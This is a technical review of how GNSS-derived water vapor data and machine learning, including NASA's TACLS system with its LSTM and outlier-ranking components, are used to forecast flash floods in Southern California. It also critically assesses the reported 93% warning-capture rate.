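Yao, Shan and Zhao (2017), in *Establishing a method of short-term rainfall forecasting based on GNSS-derived PWV*, tested whether changes in water vapor can predict rain. They used a year of hourly data from a station network in Zhejiang, a coastal province of China, and found that vapor increased sharply before rain. Their forecasting method was correct about 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 66%. If that rate is the share of rain forecasts that failed, about two in three were wrong. The method also predicted rain of any kind, which is far more common than a flash flood.

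### The floods of July 2013

Moore and colleagues reconstructed the monsoon storm of July 2013, the best-documented case from Southern California. Adding 37 stations to NOAA's analysis had reduced the average distance between stations to 30 km. On 18 July, a low-pressure system high in the atmosphere moved into northern Sonora, Mexico, and weak southerly winds carried moist air from the Gulf of California toward Yuma, Arizona. The table lists the main readings and decisions, with times in Pacific Daylight Time.

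| Time | Reading or decision |
|---|---|
| 18 July, afternoon | Balloons measure 44 mm of precipitable water at Yuma and 13 mm at San Diego |
| 19 July, 5 a.m. | A balloon measures 25 mm at San Diego; forecasters have no new reading from Yuma |
| 19 July, 7 a.m. | GNSS stations in the desert near the mountain slopes measure 45 mm |
| 19 July, 9 a.m. | A balloon measures 53 mm at Yuma; forecasters receive the result about two hours later |
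| 19 July, 9:15 p.m. | Forecasters write that the upward GNSS trend calls for a flash flood watch the next afternoon |
| 20 July, 1:34 a.m. | Forecasters issue the watch |
| 21 July, 3:43 a.m. | Forecasters issue a flash flood warning |
| 21 July, 4:00 a.m. | First report of flash flooding |

On the morning of 19 July, the stations provided data for the area between the two balloon sites. Precipitable water at Durmid Hill, near the Salton Sea, began to rise faster early in the day. Within a few hours it had passed the values at San Diego and at Glamis, a desert station about 60 km from Yuma. Forecasters also had some evidence of how high up the moisture was. At 8 a.m., three desert weather stations reported dew points (the temperature at which air becomes saturated) above 21 °C, which indicated that the air near the ground was also becoming more humid.

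The storms came when a disturbance around the low-pressure system crossed Southern California on 21 July. Heavy rain caused flash floods and debris flows in Riverside and San Diego counties, some of them on recently burned land. Floodwater trapped vehicles on Highway 78, and rocks the size of bowling balls washed down. In Riverside County, debris a meter deep covered 24 m of road. The next day, half-hour and one-hour rainfall totals at Llano, in the Antelope Valley north of Los Angeles, both exceeded the amounts expected once in 1,000 years.

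Forecasters issued the watch 26 hours and 26 minutes before the first report of flooding, which the researchers consider a significant lead time for this type of event. There is good evidence that the moisture data influenced the decision, because the forecasters cited the trend as their reason in a bulletin at the time. Ivory Small of the San Diego office said the data "eventually led to the issuance of a flash flood watch".

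It is harder to say what would have happened without the stations. Forecasters received the Yuma balloon result at about 11 a.m. on 19 July, more than fourteen hours before the watch, and would have known from it alone that very moist air had arrived. The GNSS stations had shown high moisture about four hours before that result, as well as where the moisture was and that it was still increasing.

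The moisture data were less useful for predicting when the flood would happen. Moisture at the desert stations passed the 35 mm guide value about 45 hours before the first flood report, so 19 July was a very humid day without a reported flash flood. Forecasters expected the danger on the afternoon of 20 July, but the first report came early on 21 July, and several more areas flooded that afternoon. The passage of the disturbance and the winds over the mountains determined the timing.

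The warning preceded the first report by only 17 minutes. Moore and colleagues write that the GNSS data contributed to both watches and warnings, but the watch is the only decision they trace to a particular reading. Their account of how forecasters use the data also fits watches better than warnings. If a weather model predicts rising moisture and the stations do not confirm it, forecasters tend to doubt the model and wait. If the stations show the rise continuing or speeding up, they issue the watch sooner. The researchers expect very high readings to lead to earlier warnings too, but the case does not show how much earlier. This matters for TACLS because its main test uses warnings.

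A single case can show that the method is workable, but not how often moisture rises without a flood. The researchers chose this case because a flood occurred. Several of them, including Small, had worked on the project or in the forecast offices. The researchers also say the data affected forecasts similarly in several storms of the 2014 monsoon season.

In tests across many storms, NOAA's winter forecasts improved when its weather models used GNSS moisture data, and they improved more as stations were added in the central and eastern United States. An improvement in summer rain forecasts was harder to confirm, especially in the Southwest, which had few independent observations to check them against. Summer rain also depends more on instability, and moisture varies more from place to place in summer.

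### Telling floods from humid days

Ziskin Ziv and Reuveni (2022), in *Flash Floods Prediction Using Precipitable Water Vapor*, tested whether software could predict a flood from vapor readings. They paired each of nine GNSS stations in the arid part of the Eastern Mediterranean with a stream gauge within 15 km. The gauges had recorded 151 floods for which there were vapor data, and 107 remained after the researchers removed floods that came within 24 hours of each other.

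For each flood, the software received hourly precipitable water for the preceding 24 hours. The researchers subtracted the usual daily and seasonal pattern, so each value measured how unusual the moisture was for that station and time of year. An extended version added 24 hourly pressure readings from a single weather station and the day of the year, for 49 numbers in total. The researchers also randomly selected 107 periods that were not followed by a flood. The software predicted whether a flood would occur in the next hour.

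The researchers trained three common classifiers: a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates the two groups of examples; a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees; and a multilayer perceptron, which is a simple neural network. All three performed similarly well, and adding pressure data improved them. The support vector machine had the best and most consistent results on a measure that compares detections with false alarms across all possible alert thresholds.

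The most useful vapor readings were those from two to six hours before the flood. With TACLS's latency of 15 to 30 minutes, a forecaster would receive them about one and a half to almost six hours before the flood. That is encouraging, but the classifiers also had readings up to the last hour and predicted only the hour that followed, so they did not give several hours' warning. *Forecasting floods using machine learning with an accuracy of over 90%*, an article on the Israeli science news site Hayadan, describes the work as an attempt to predict floods up to 24 hours ahead, but 24 hours seems to be the length of the input rather than the lead time.

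The "over 90%" in the title is a figure from Reuveni, and it depends heavily on the ratio of flood to non-flood periods in the test. Half of the periods in the main test came before a flood, but the researchers estimated that a station actually has about one flood in 75 days. They therefore ran a second test with 36 flood periods and 2,639 non-flood periods. The classifiers still detected most of the floods, but a much smaller share of their alerts was correct.

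A hypothetical classifier that detects 90% of floods and gives a false alarm in 10% of non-flood periods shows why:

| | Balanced test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Flood periods | 36 | 36 |
| Non-flood periods | 36 | 2,639 |
| Floods detected | 32 | 32 |
| False alarms | 4 | 264 |
| Share of all answers that are correct | 89% | 90% |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 89% | 11% |

The classifier is equally good in both tests, and its overall accuracy hardly changes. But in the realistic test, eight of every nine alerts are false. A program that never predicted a flood would be correct 98.7% of the time in that test, so 90% accuracy is not impressive by itself.

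Even the realistic test may have been easier than a forecaster's task. The researchers chose non-flood periods that had complete data, without requiring them to be humid, so many were probably ordinary dry days, which are easy to rule out. When the software was given the day of the year, the season may also have helped it, because 30 of the floods happened in January and none in July or August. A harder test would compare floods only with equally moist periods in the same season. The lack of summer floods also makes the study a better guide to California's winter storms than to its monsoon.

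Reuveni and colleagues later added lightning to the data. They counted the strikes within 10 km of each station for each of the 24 hours and retrained the support vector machine. In a test with 56 quiet days for each flood, the detection rate was 95% and the false alarm ratio was 32%. Detecting 19 of 20 floods with nine false alarms would give these scores. In that case, one more miss would have lowered the detection rate to 90%.

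The researchers found that adding lightning data made the alerts considerably more precise. This suggests that many humid periods had resembled floods in the vapor and pressure data alone. Lightning data can rule out some of these periods because lightning occurs only once a storm has formed. For the same reason, it may come too late to give much extra warning. The classifier again had data up to the hour before the flood.

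### Wet delay in a global weather model

Another test of moisture data is whether they improve forecasts from a model that already has detailed information about the atmosphere. Trentini, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Integrating GNSS-Derived Zenith Wet Delay into a Weather Foundation Model*, using Microsoft's Aurora, a large neural network that learned to forecast weather from past conditions and other models' output. They trained two versions to predict rainfall over six hours, with the same settings and number of training steps, but gave the zenith wet delay to only one.

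The researchers trained both on data from 2010 to 2018 and tested them on April to December 2020. Their main measure was the equitable threat score, which gives credit for correctly forecast events but not for those that a forecaster would get right by chance:

ETS = (H − C) / (H + M + F − C)

H is the number of events the model predicted correctly, M the number it missed, and F the number of false alarms. C is the number of correct predictions expected by chance. A perfect score is 1. An event here is a six-hour rainfall total above a given level.

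| Rainfall above the level of | Without wet delay | With wet delay | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of totals | 0.695 | 0.703 | 1.2% |
| 90% of totals | 0.656 | 0.669 | 1.9% |
| 95% of totals | 0.581 | 0.604 | 3.9% |
| 99% of totals | 0.395 | 0.430 | 8.8% |

The gain was largest for the heaviest rain. The same pattern appeared in a South Asian monsoon episode, a typhoon and a hurricane. Using wet delay reduced the average error by 0.7 to 2.2 mm where the rain was heaviest, but made no difference or slightly worsened the forecast in light and moderate rain. The advantage for heavy rain disappeared in forecasts more than about 60 or 70 hours ahead.

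The results show less clearly what raw station data would add. Aurora requires a value for every point on a global grid, so the researchers used estimates from another machine learning model. That model was trained on data from more than 19,000 GNSS stations, but it calculated wet delay from the humidity in a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. Trentini and colleagues expect raw station data to help more, because the gridded estimates smooth out local variation.

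Part of the gain may have come from giving Aurora the total vapor directly, rather than from new information. A version of Aurora about a twelfth of the size gained 50% on the heaviest rain, from 0.203 to 0.304. The researchers suggest that a smaller network has more trouble working out the total from the humidity values it already has at separate heights. A third version, given a vapor total calculated only from the reanalysis, would help separate the two effects.

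The statistical evidence is also limited because the researchers trained each main version only once, as repeating the training many times would have taken too much computing. They compared ten snapshots from late in the training, and wet delay improved the score for the heaviest rain in eight of them. The gain was consistent within this pair of training runs, but another pair might give a somewhat different gain.

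Two further details call for caution in Southern California. Wet delay made the forecast slightly worse in a few regions, which were generally dry, and each grid cell is about 28 km from north to south, large enough to contain several canyons. The study supports using wet delay to forecast widespread heavy rain, but it cannot show whether wet delay helps locate a flash flood.

### The rarity of heavy rain

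Zhang and colleagues compared 17 machine learning models on a task closer to that of TACLS. Each model received up to 24 hours of precipitable water, temperature, pressure, humidity, wind speed and rainfall at one station, and predicted the rain there for the next six hours or less. The full dataset, RainfallBench, covers 2018 to 2023, and the main comparison used one station from each continent.

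Averaged over all hours, the models' errors were small, from 0.25 to 0.34 mm, largely because most hours had no rain. In hours with more than 4 mm, the average error was between 3.9 and 4.6 mm. A model that always predicted no rain would be off by just over 4 mm in an hour that barely passed this threshold, so errors this large mean the models missed much of the heavy rain. At the station closest to Southern California, in dry western Nevada, the error in such hours was 3.6 to 4.0 mm. The 4 mm threshold is less than a third of the hourly rate that threatens burned slopes in Ventura County.

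The comparison in RainfallBench does not measure how much vapor data helped, because it does not include the same models run without that data. It also tests each station alone, so the models could not use the early notice that a network like the one in Southern California can provide by recording moist air at one station before it reaches the next.

*RainBalance* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, examined the shortage of heavy rain in the training data. At a station in Japan, 81% of hours were dry and 1.3% had at least 8 mm of rain. A model can achieve a low average error on such data by predicting little or no rain most of the time. Flash floods are even rarer. The Israeli estimate of one flood in 75 days is equivalent to about one hour in 1,800, compared with one hour in 79 for heavy rain at the Japanese station.

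The researchers also point out that a record of zero rain can mean either a clear sky or the heavy, humid air before a storm. A model that learns to treat both as "dry" may miss signs of coming rain. They therefore added a component that uses all the measurements to sort the hours into six types of weather, estimates how likely each type is, and passes the result to the forecasting model.

The addition lowered the average error in 93% of the 56 combinations of model, station and forecast length the researchers tried. The results were less consistent for heavy rain, which they tested at only one station, in China's Yangtze basin, with data every 15 minutes. There, the addition reduced the average error from 4.1 to 2.7 mm for forecasts of two and a half hours and from 4.3 to 3.8 mm for three hours, but raised it by about 5% for an hour and a half.

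They also tried penalizing a model heavily during training when it underestimated extreme rain. At the Japanese station, this raised the mean squared error of two-hour forecasts from 1.0 to 5.7. The penalties became so large that training was unstable.

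## How the software separates storms from data faults and scores the risk

A sharp rise in wet delay can come from moist air or from a fault in the data, and moist air does not always lead to a flash flood. TACLS therefore needs to check the data and estimate the flood risk. NASA and SOPAC have explained what these two steps are for, but have published much less about how they work.

### One reading from station to map

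The table follows a reading for 9:00 a.m. at one station, roughly in the order that NASA's June account suggests.

| Step | What happens | What NASA and SOPAC have described |
|---|---|---|
| Station | The receiver tracks the satellites in view | The network and its equipment |
| Delay estimate | Software calculates a wet delay and two gradients for 9:00 | The full method for archived data, but only the inputs and latency for live data |
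| Anomaly check | Software compares the reading with normal behavior | A connection to a JPL toolbox called DORA, but not the method chosen |
| Transient or artifact | Software sorts anomalies into weather and faults | The purpose only |
| Warning probability | A neural network estimates how likely flash flood warning conditions are | The type of network and its inputs |
| Map | MGViz colors areas by probability | The open-source software behind it |

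The delay estimate is the best-documented step. Bock, Fang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Extended Solid Earth Science ESDR System (ES3)* how JPL calculates delays for the ESESES project's archive. JPL's software treats the wet delay as a random walk, a quantity that drifts by a small random amount at each step. It allows a typical drift of 0.9 mm in five minutes and 3 mm in an hour, tighter than the settings used in Chile (5 mm) and Sweden (10 mm).

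A real surge can be much faster than the typical drift of about 10 mm of wet delay in 12 hours. In July 2013, balloons over San Diego recorded a 12 mm rise in precipitable water in about 12 hours, equivalent to roughly 70 mm of wet delay. Clear evidence from the satellites outweighs the setting, but the setting may still flatten the start of a surge.

JPL takes its starting value for the hydrostatic delay from a model of typical conditions, not from a barometer. If TACLS uses the resulting wet delay without correcting for the actual pressure, a 10 hPa drop in pressure would make a surge as large as the one in 2013 look about a third smaller.

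The archive also uses final satellite orbits, which become available after 7 to 10 days, too late for a live system. If the researchers trained the model on archived delays, its training data was somewhat cleaner than the data it now receives. The average difference is probably small, but an occasional bad orbit or clock value could look like a change in moisture, and the training data would have contained few such errors.

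### Anomalies, transients and artifacts

An anomaly is a reading that differs markedly from what is normal for the station, whatever the cause. NASA defines an artifact as a false feature or distortion in the data, and a transient as a time-sensitive physical event, such as heavy precipitation.

The geophysicists who run the stations already used both terms. To them, a transient is a real movement of the ground that departs from its steady drift, for example after an earthquake. *GNSS Products at NASA's CDDIS for Disaster Monitoring, Crustal Deformation, Extreme Weather* (Bock, 2022) showed the position record of a Los Angeles station with two jumps, one from a change of antenna and the other from the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquake. The jumps can look alike in a single record, but the earthquake moved almost 300 stations, while an antenna change affects only one.

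Three cases show how the definitions apply to moisture:

Suppose that, in a receiver fault, the software miscounts the cycles of a signal and the wet delay jumps by 20 mm between 9:00 and 9:05. The jump is both an anomaly and an artifact. One clue is its speed, since the 2013 surge rose by only about 0.5 mm per five minutes on average. Another is that the delay at neighboring stations does not change. The second clue is less reliable in summer, when a small thunderstorm may affect only one station, so a strict comparison with neighbors would discard some real storms.

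If the station drops out from 9:00 to 9:40, the software has no readings to classify and must handle the gap some other way. Filling it with zeros would make the return of a normal 230 mm wet delay look like an enormous surge, while repeating the last value may hide a real one. The safest approach is to mark the values as missing. The first values after a gap are also less reliable, because the software has to estimate the number of cycles again. Researchers can fill gaps in an archive when late data arrive, but a forecaster cannot wait for that. NASA and SOPAC do not explain how TACLS handles gaps, though power and communications are most likely to fail during a storm.

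On 19 July 2013 the air was very humid, but no flash flood was reported. The rise in moisture was a transient, meaning a real change rather than a data fault, so even a perfect artifact check would have let it through. Only the risk estimate could have kept the warning probability low.

The ESESES team still relies partly on people to identify artifacts in station positions. According to Bock and colleagues, most false jumps come from antenna changes. The team tracks these changes and then checks the record for a significant jump. Automatic methods exist, but the researchers call them "not foolproof". They describe late equipment records as a "pernicious" problem because the software then processes the data with the wrong antenna. SOPAC's *NASA ESESES MEaSUREs Scripps/JPL* also mentions a list of problematic stations in western North America.

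By default, the team's software also ignores any daily position more than 25 mm horizontally or 35 mm vertically from the fitted curve. These limits work for ground positions because the ground usually moves by millimeters. A 35 mm limit on the wet delay would be a poor choice because a surge like the one in 2013 exceeds it. A check for artifacts in the moisture data has to consider the shape of the change and its spread between stations as well as its size.

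### Ranking outliers with DORA

NASA writes that TACLS includes elements of JPL's Domain-agnostic Outlier Ranking Algorithms, or DORA. *Domain-Agnostic Outlier Ranking Algorithms* (Kerner, Rebbapragada, Wagstaff and colleagues, 2022) describes DORA as a toolbox for scientists who want to find unusual items in a dataset without writing much code. Rebbapragada is also a co-investigator on TACLS. The user chooses the data and one or more of seven methods in a settings file. Each method scores every item, and DORA sorts the items from most to least unusual.

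| Method | How it scores an item | Likely effect with moisture data |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Summarizes the data with a few common patterns and measures how badly they reproduce the item | Finds readings that break the usual pattern, but may pass over a large surge that follows it |
| DEMUD | Selects the most unusual item, adds it to the known patterns, then looks for the next | Finds different kinds of fault quickly, but ranks repeated surges lower |
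| Reed-Xiaoli (RX) detector | Measures the distance from the average, allowing for how the variables normally vary together | Flags large changes and odd combinations |
| Local RX | Compares a pixel with a ring of pixels around it | Needs an image or grid, so it cannot use station records directly |
| Isolation forest | Splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate the item from the rest | Flags rare values, which need few splits |
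| Negative sampling | Invents anomalies across a wide range of values, trains a classifier to tell them from real data, and uses its probability | Depends on whether the invented anomalies resemble real ones |
| Probabilistic autoencoder | Compresses and rebuilds the item with a neural network, then scores the rebuilding error, the item's likelihood, or both | Can learn complex patterns, but needs plenty of normal data |

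A small example with invented numbers shows how two of these methods can disagree. Each reading consists of the change in wet delay over an hour at one station and the average change at its neighbors. Both normally average zero and have a standard deviation (typical spread) of 10 mm. They usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If a and b are the two changes divided by 10 mm, and r is the correlation, the RX score d is:

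d² = (a² − 2·r·a·b + b²) / (1 − r²)

PCA with a single pattern assumes that the station and its neighbors change equally. It scores a reading by its distance in millimeters from the closest pair of equal changes.

| Reading | Change at station | Change at neighbors | RX score | PCA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 10 mm | 8 mm | 1.0 | 1.4 mm |
| Regional moisture surge | 30 mm | 30 mm | 3.1 | 0 mm |
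| Receiver fault | 30 mm | 0 mm | 6.9 | 21.2 mm |

For the fault, a is 3 and b is 0, so d² is 9 / 0.19, or 47.4, and d is 6.9. The surge gets a much lower score because a station normally changes with its neighbors. PCA ranks the surge below the ordinary hour because the common pattern reproduces it perfectly. Both methods detect the fault well, but a forecaster who looked only at the highest score would see the fault before the storm.

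The ESESES team uses PCA differently, to remove noise from station positions. It estimates the errors that stations across western North America share and subtracts them, which makes movements of the crust easier to see. In moisture data, the change that stations share may be the storm itself, and subtracting it would remove the signal that forecasters need.

DORA can also group the highest-ranked items by similarity, which the researchers suggest as a way to separate noise and artifacts from scientifically interesting cases. In the example, faults and surges would probably fall into separate groups. Someone would still have to label the groups or train a classifier to do it.

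To use the scores for live alerts, the developers also have to set a threshold for how unusual a reading must be before the software passes it on. A ranking alone is not enough, because some reading always ranks highest, even on a dry day. NASA does not give such a threshold for TACLS.

Kerner and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets and found that none was best on all of them. PCA was best at finding faulty entries in a galaxy catalog, the isolation forest at picking out Mars rocks that a mission scientist considered novel, and negative sampling at detecting mislabeled crop fields in Kenya. PCA and DEMUD tied for the highest precision on a standard set of images. The researchers did not tune the methods for each dataset, and doing so could change the rankings.

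The crop test is the closest to TACLS because it used time series, but its readings were monthly and came from satellite radar. Of its 113 locations, 37 were wrong, so picking locations at random would have found a wrong one about a third of the time. None of the tests involved atmospheric moisture or readings that arrive every five minutes. They support trying several methods but do not show which would work for TACLS.

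NASA does not specify which parts of DORA are in TACLS. It names a second JPL source, the Time-series Forecasting, Evaluation, and Deployment program, but does not describe it.

### The Integrated Extreme Weather Dataset

Unlike outlier detection, calculating a warning probability requires examples of floods. The researchers used their combined record of station data, atmospheric rivers, precipitation and past warnings, which SOPAC calls the Integrated Extreme Weather Dataset.

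These sources cover different areas and lengths of time. A station reports a value for one point every five minutes, while a warning covers a polygon and has a start and an end. An atmospheric river catalog lists large bands of moisture, and precipitation data may be hourly or daily totals. In a catalog with one entry every six hours, each entry spans 72 station readings. A daily rainfall total does not show which hours were wet.

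The Los Angeles County warning of 24 December 2025, for example, ran from 5:56 a.m. until noon, a period that includes 73 five-minute readings from each station. The simplest rule labels those readings "warning" at every station inside the polygon and "no warning" everywhere else. But a station just outside may have recorded the same moist air, and one farther upwind may have recorded the best evidence. The times also have to be matched, because weather data commonly use universal time, which is eight hours ahead of California in winter. Without that correction, the labels would fall on the wrong part of the storm.

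Which hours are labeled matters even more. If the label covers only the hours when a warning was in effect, the model learns to recognize conditions during a warning. To predict warnings, it also needs labels on the hours before one. SOPAC writes that the system identifies "flash-flood warning conditions", which could mean conditions during a warning or before one.

Only the earliest stations have the three decades of data that NASA refers to. According to Bock, the first continuous stations in Southern California date from 1991 and 1992, and the region's 250-station network from 1999. Position data from 1992 to 1995 are noisier because the satellite orbits were less exact. Until 2007 the Weather Service issued flash flood warnings for whole counties, which in Southern California can include both coast and desert, so a label from 1998 is much less precise than one from 2018.

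Labels are scarce even in such a long record. One station produces 105,120 five-minute readings a year. If it lies inside two warnings a year, each lasting three hours, only 72 of those readings (0.07%) carry the label. Consecutive readings in a storm are nearly the same, so these amount to fewer than 72 independent examples. In thirty years the station would have data for about 60 warnings, and neighboring stations would share many of them.

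This also affects how researchers should divide the data for testing. If they assign individual readings at random, the model may train on a 9:00 reading and be tested on the 9:05 reading from the same storm, which makes the test too easy. They have to put each storm, and preferably each season, entirely in either the training set or the test set. SOPAC refers to "independent testing" but does not describe how the researchers separated the data.

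Other groups face a similar shortage of flood records. Google's researchers used AI to process news reports to help predict flash floods (Wittenberg, 2026, *Google uses news reports, AI to forecast flash flooding*). The TACLS researchers used official warnings, which are easier to collect and have exact times.

### How an LSTM follows a storm

SOPAC describes the model as a multi-task long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a time series step by step and keeps a running memory of earlier values. This suits moisture data because the meaning of a wet delay value depends on the values before it. A wet delay of 230 mm may be the front of a moisture surge if it follows six hours of steady increase, or the end of one if it follows a slow decline.

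The LSTM receives the zenith wet delay and the horizontal gradients for each station every five minutes. With a north and an east gradient, that makes three numbers per step. A 24-hour window would contain 288 steps, or 864 numbers per station.

At each step t, a standard LSTM combines the new readings, x_t, with its previous output, h_(t−1). It calculates three gates and a candidate for the memory:

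f_t = σ(W_f · x_t + U_f · h_(t−1) + b_f)

i_t = σ(W_i · x_t + U_i · h_(t−1) + b_i)

o_t = σ(W_o · x_t + U_o · h_(t−1) + b_o)

g_t = tanh(W_g · x_t + U_g · h_(t−1) + b_g)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and tanh turns it into one between −1 and 1. The values of W, U and b are the weights, which the network learns in training. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate i_t how much of the candidate g_t to add, and the output gate o_t how much of the memory to use now. The new memory c_t and output h_t are:

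c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

Suppose one of the many memory cells in a real network has an old memory of 0.80, a forget gate of 0.95, an input gate of 0.60 and a candidate of 0.50. Its new memory is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 1.06. If the output gate is 0.70, the output is 0.70 × tanh(1.06), or 0.55. If this cell has learned to track rising moisture, another rise in the next reading increases its memory further.

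The forget gate controls how long the network retains information. A gate held at 0.95 multiplies the stored value by 0.95 at each step, so only 2.5% remains after six hours, or 72 steps. At 0.99, 48% remains after six hours and 5.5% after a day. The network therefore needs some gates very close to 1 to model slowly building moisture, but may need shorter memory for a sudden thunderstorm. It can learn both long-memory and short-memory cells if the training data include enough of both kinds of storm.

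Other researchers have used an LSTM with these measurements. Zhang and colleagues mention a rain forecasting method that combined an LSTM with a random forest. Its developers tested it on data from a single GNSS station in Tuscany from 2021 to 2023. Zhang and colleagues note that most such work is limited to a few stations in one region or to vapor alone.

A standard LSTM has no built-in information about where stations are. If it processes each station separately, it cannot follow a surge from one to the next, although the gradients partly show where the moist air is. If it processes all stations together, it can learn how their readings relate, but a missing station then affects the whole input. SOPAC does not say which arrangement the researchers chose.

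SOPAC lists a preprint about the model, *Real-Time Flash-Flood Warning Prediction Using GNSS Water Vapor Observations and Deep Learning*. Neither SOPAC's summary nor NASA's announcements give the number of layers, the length of the input window, the loss function or the division of the data. The equations above describe a standard LSTM, and the TACLS version may differ in detail.

### Learning several tasks together

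A multi-task network shares its first layers among several outputs. The LSTM produces one summary of the recent data, h, and a separate small output layer uses it for each task. A typical output layer for warnings calculates:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here p is the warning probability, and w and b are weights used only for this task. The probability is 12% when w · h + b is −2 and 82% when it is 1.5. Another output layer could use the same h to estimate rainfall or recognize an atmospheric river. SOPAC writes that the model learns "storm evolution and flash-flood-warning conditions", but does not list the outputs. The three added data sources suggest one output each for atmospheric rivers, heavy precipitation and warnings.

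In training, the network tries to reduce a combined error, or loss:

L = L_warning + α · L_river + β · L_rain

The numbers α and β set how much the other tasks count. Every task changes the shared weights, so the network also learns from storms that did not lead to a warning.

The main argument for training on several tasks is that warnings are rare, while rain and atmospheric rivers are much more common. By learning to recognize these, the shared layers can learn how moisture builds and moves even with few examples of warnings. The extra tasks may also make it harder for the network to memorize accidental features of the few warned storms. The type of storm also matters for the risk, since the same wet delay can be ordinary in August and exceptional in January.

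Yoon and Park (2024), in *Enhancing flood forecasting and warning precision through multi-task deep learning approaches*, found evidence for this in river forecasting. Their networks used 12 hours of data to predict conditions from 10 minutes to 6 hours ahead. A network trained on both the water level and the flood risk threshold consistently did better than one trained on a single task. But those tasks are more closely related than atmospheric rivers and flash flood warnings are, because the water level largely determines whether a river passes a threshold.

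The tasks can also interfere with each other. Atmospheric rivers are broad and mostly occur in winter, so learning to recognize them may push the shared layers toward slow, widespread changes. An atmospheric river catalog gives a dangerous July monsoon surge the same "no atmospheric river" label as a dry day, so the network has to learn the difference from the rainfall and warning tasks. SOPAC reports that the model worked across atmospheric rivers, monsoon storms and Tropical Storm Hilary, which is reassuring. But neither SOPAC nor NASA reports a comparison with a network trained only on warnings, which would show whether the additional tasks helped.

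### Two official accounts of the model

NASA and SOPAC describe the center of the system differently.

| | NASA, June 2026 | SOPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | An anomaly detector | A multi-task LSTM |
| Where it belongs | Inside TACLS | In the ESESES project, which sends its output to TACLS |
| What it looks for | Unusual increases in moisture | Storm development and flash flood warning conditions |
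| What it produces | A decision between artifact and transient | A probability of warning conditions |
| Role of TACLS | The whole system, including the map | The machine learning framework between the LSTM and the map |

An anomaly detector learns what is normal and can work without labels, while a warning classifier learns from labeled examples which conditions accompany a particular outcome. The harmless surge of 19 July 2013 should get a high score from a detector and, ideally, a low one from a classifier.

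The maps are the best evidence of how the accounts fit together. NASA's March announcement includes a map from the Christmas 2025 trial that shows "flash flood warning (FFW) probabilities generated by TACLS". SOPAC presents the same kind of map as the output of its model. Most outlier scores are not probabilities of a warning, and a model needs past warnings to learn such a probability. The LSTM is therefore the most likely source of the red areas on both maps. NASA may be using "anomaly detector" as a loose name for the LSTM, or it may be describing a separate detector that SOPAC leaves out.

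If there are two models, their order matters. Running the artifact check first lets the software remove a false jump before it reaches the LSTM. SOPAC describes the opposite order, with the LSTM's output going to TACLS. In that case, a false jump would affect the probability, and perhaps the LSTM's memory for the next few hours, before the check ran. The check could then hide the result on the map but could not easily recover the correct probability. The developers could also check the data at both points.

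The accounts may differ partly because TACLS and ESESES have separate NASA grants, although Bock leads both projects and Moore works on both. In each account, the project being described has the central role.

### What "continuous learning" means

NASA and SOPAC report that TACLS was trained on past data and runs in near real time. Although its name ends in "Continuous Learning System", they do not describe it updating its weights as new data arrive after the original training, which is what continuous or continual learning usually means in machine learning. They also report no retraining schedule, updated version or test of whether updates improve the results.

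When a new reading arrives, an LSTM updates its memory, c_t, but the weights W, U and b stay the same. Its estimate for 9:05 can therefore differ from its estimate for 9:00 without any further learning. The stations are called "continuously operating" because they record data all the time, which doesn't mean that the model learns continuously.

Technicians replace and add antennas, processing software changes, and the Weather Service may change when it issues warnings. Without retraining, the model could slowly become less accurate with no obvious failure.

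But retraining has risks. A network that learns only from the newest data can lose what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. After a winter with many atmospheric rivers, an update might improve winter forecasts but make the next summer's worse. Also, if TACLS influences forecasters' warnings and those warnings become its new labels, the model partly learns from its own earlier output. A cautious team would retrain on the old and new data together and test each version on past storms of every type before forecasters used it.

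### Released code and data

NASA wrote in March that the training data were already public and free to download, but in June it wrote that both the software and the training data "will be open-source". Neither announcement gives a download address for the combined dataset, the TACLS code or the trained model.

Several components are public, including NASA's *Daily 5-Minute GNSS Precise Point Positioning Tropospheric Estimates Product*, which provides delays from 1992 to the present through the agency's archive of geodetic data. It includes precipitable water only for stations with weather instruments on site, and uses surface readings taken within 30 minutes of the delay estimate. The product has two versions, one from an older generation of JPL's processing software and one from a newer generation. Combining them can create artificial jumps in the data where one replaces the other.

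NASA Harvest, NASA's agriculture program, hosts the code for *DORA (Domain-agnostic Outlier Ranking Algorithms)* in a public repository, and the datasets from DORA's four tests are also public. The mapping software that MGViz builds on is open source, according to SOPAC.

An outside team could use the public delays and past warnings to build a similar dataset and train its own LSTM. To check the published TACLS results, the team would also need the researchers' rules for matching warnings to stations, their split of storms into training and test sets, and preferably the trained weights.

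## What capturing 93% of issued warnings shows

NASA reported in June 2026 that, in simulations using severe weather from 2017 to 2023, TACLS captured 93% of the flash flood warnings the Weather Service had issued. SOPAC puts the figure at "approximately 93%" and says it comes from independent testing. The storms included atmospheric rivers, summer monsoon storms and the remnants of tropical cyclones such as Tropical Storm Hilary. SOPAC adds that "early detections occurred in a subset of events", meaning the software sometimes flagged the danger before forecasters issued their warning.

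The 93% is a detection rate, the share of issued warnings that the software also flagged. A useful tool needs a high detection rate, but software that flagged all of Southern California every day would capture 100% of the warnings. To judge the result, a forecaster would also need the number of false alarms, the probability threshold for an alert, the number of warnings in the test and the lead times. Neither NASA's announcements nor SOPAC's summary of the preprint gives any of these.

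### The size of the test

A 93% detection rate is more precise when it comes from hundreds of warnings than from a handful. The table gives the range of true detection rates consistent with this result at 95% confidence, for three possible test sizes.

| Warnings in the test | Captured | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14 | 70 to 99% |
| 100 | 93 | 86 to 97% |
| 300 | 279 | 90 to 95% |

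The calculation treats each warning as a separate piece of evidence, which overstates the evidence when several warnings come from the same storm. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) lists every notice for the flood that killed 117 people in that Texas county on 4 July 2025. Forecasters issued six new flash flood warnings for parts of the county that day, and nine more that extended earlier ones. A test could count the same disaster as one event, six warnings or fifteen. If the software performed well on this storm, counting all fifteen would raise its score the most.

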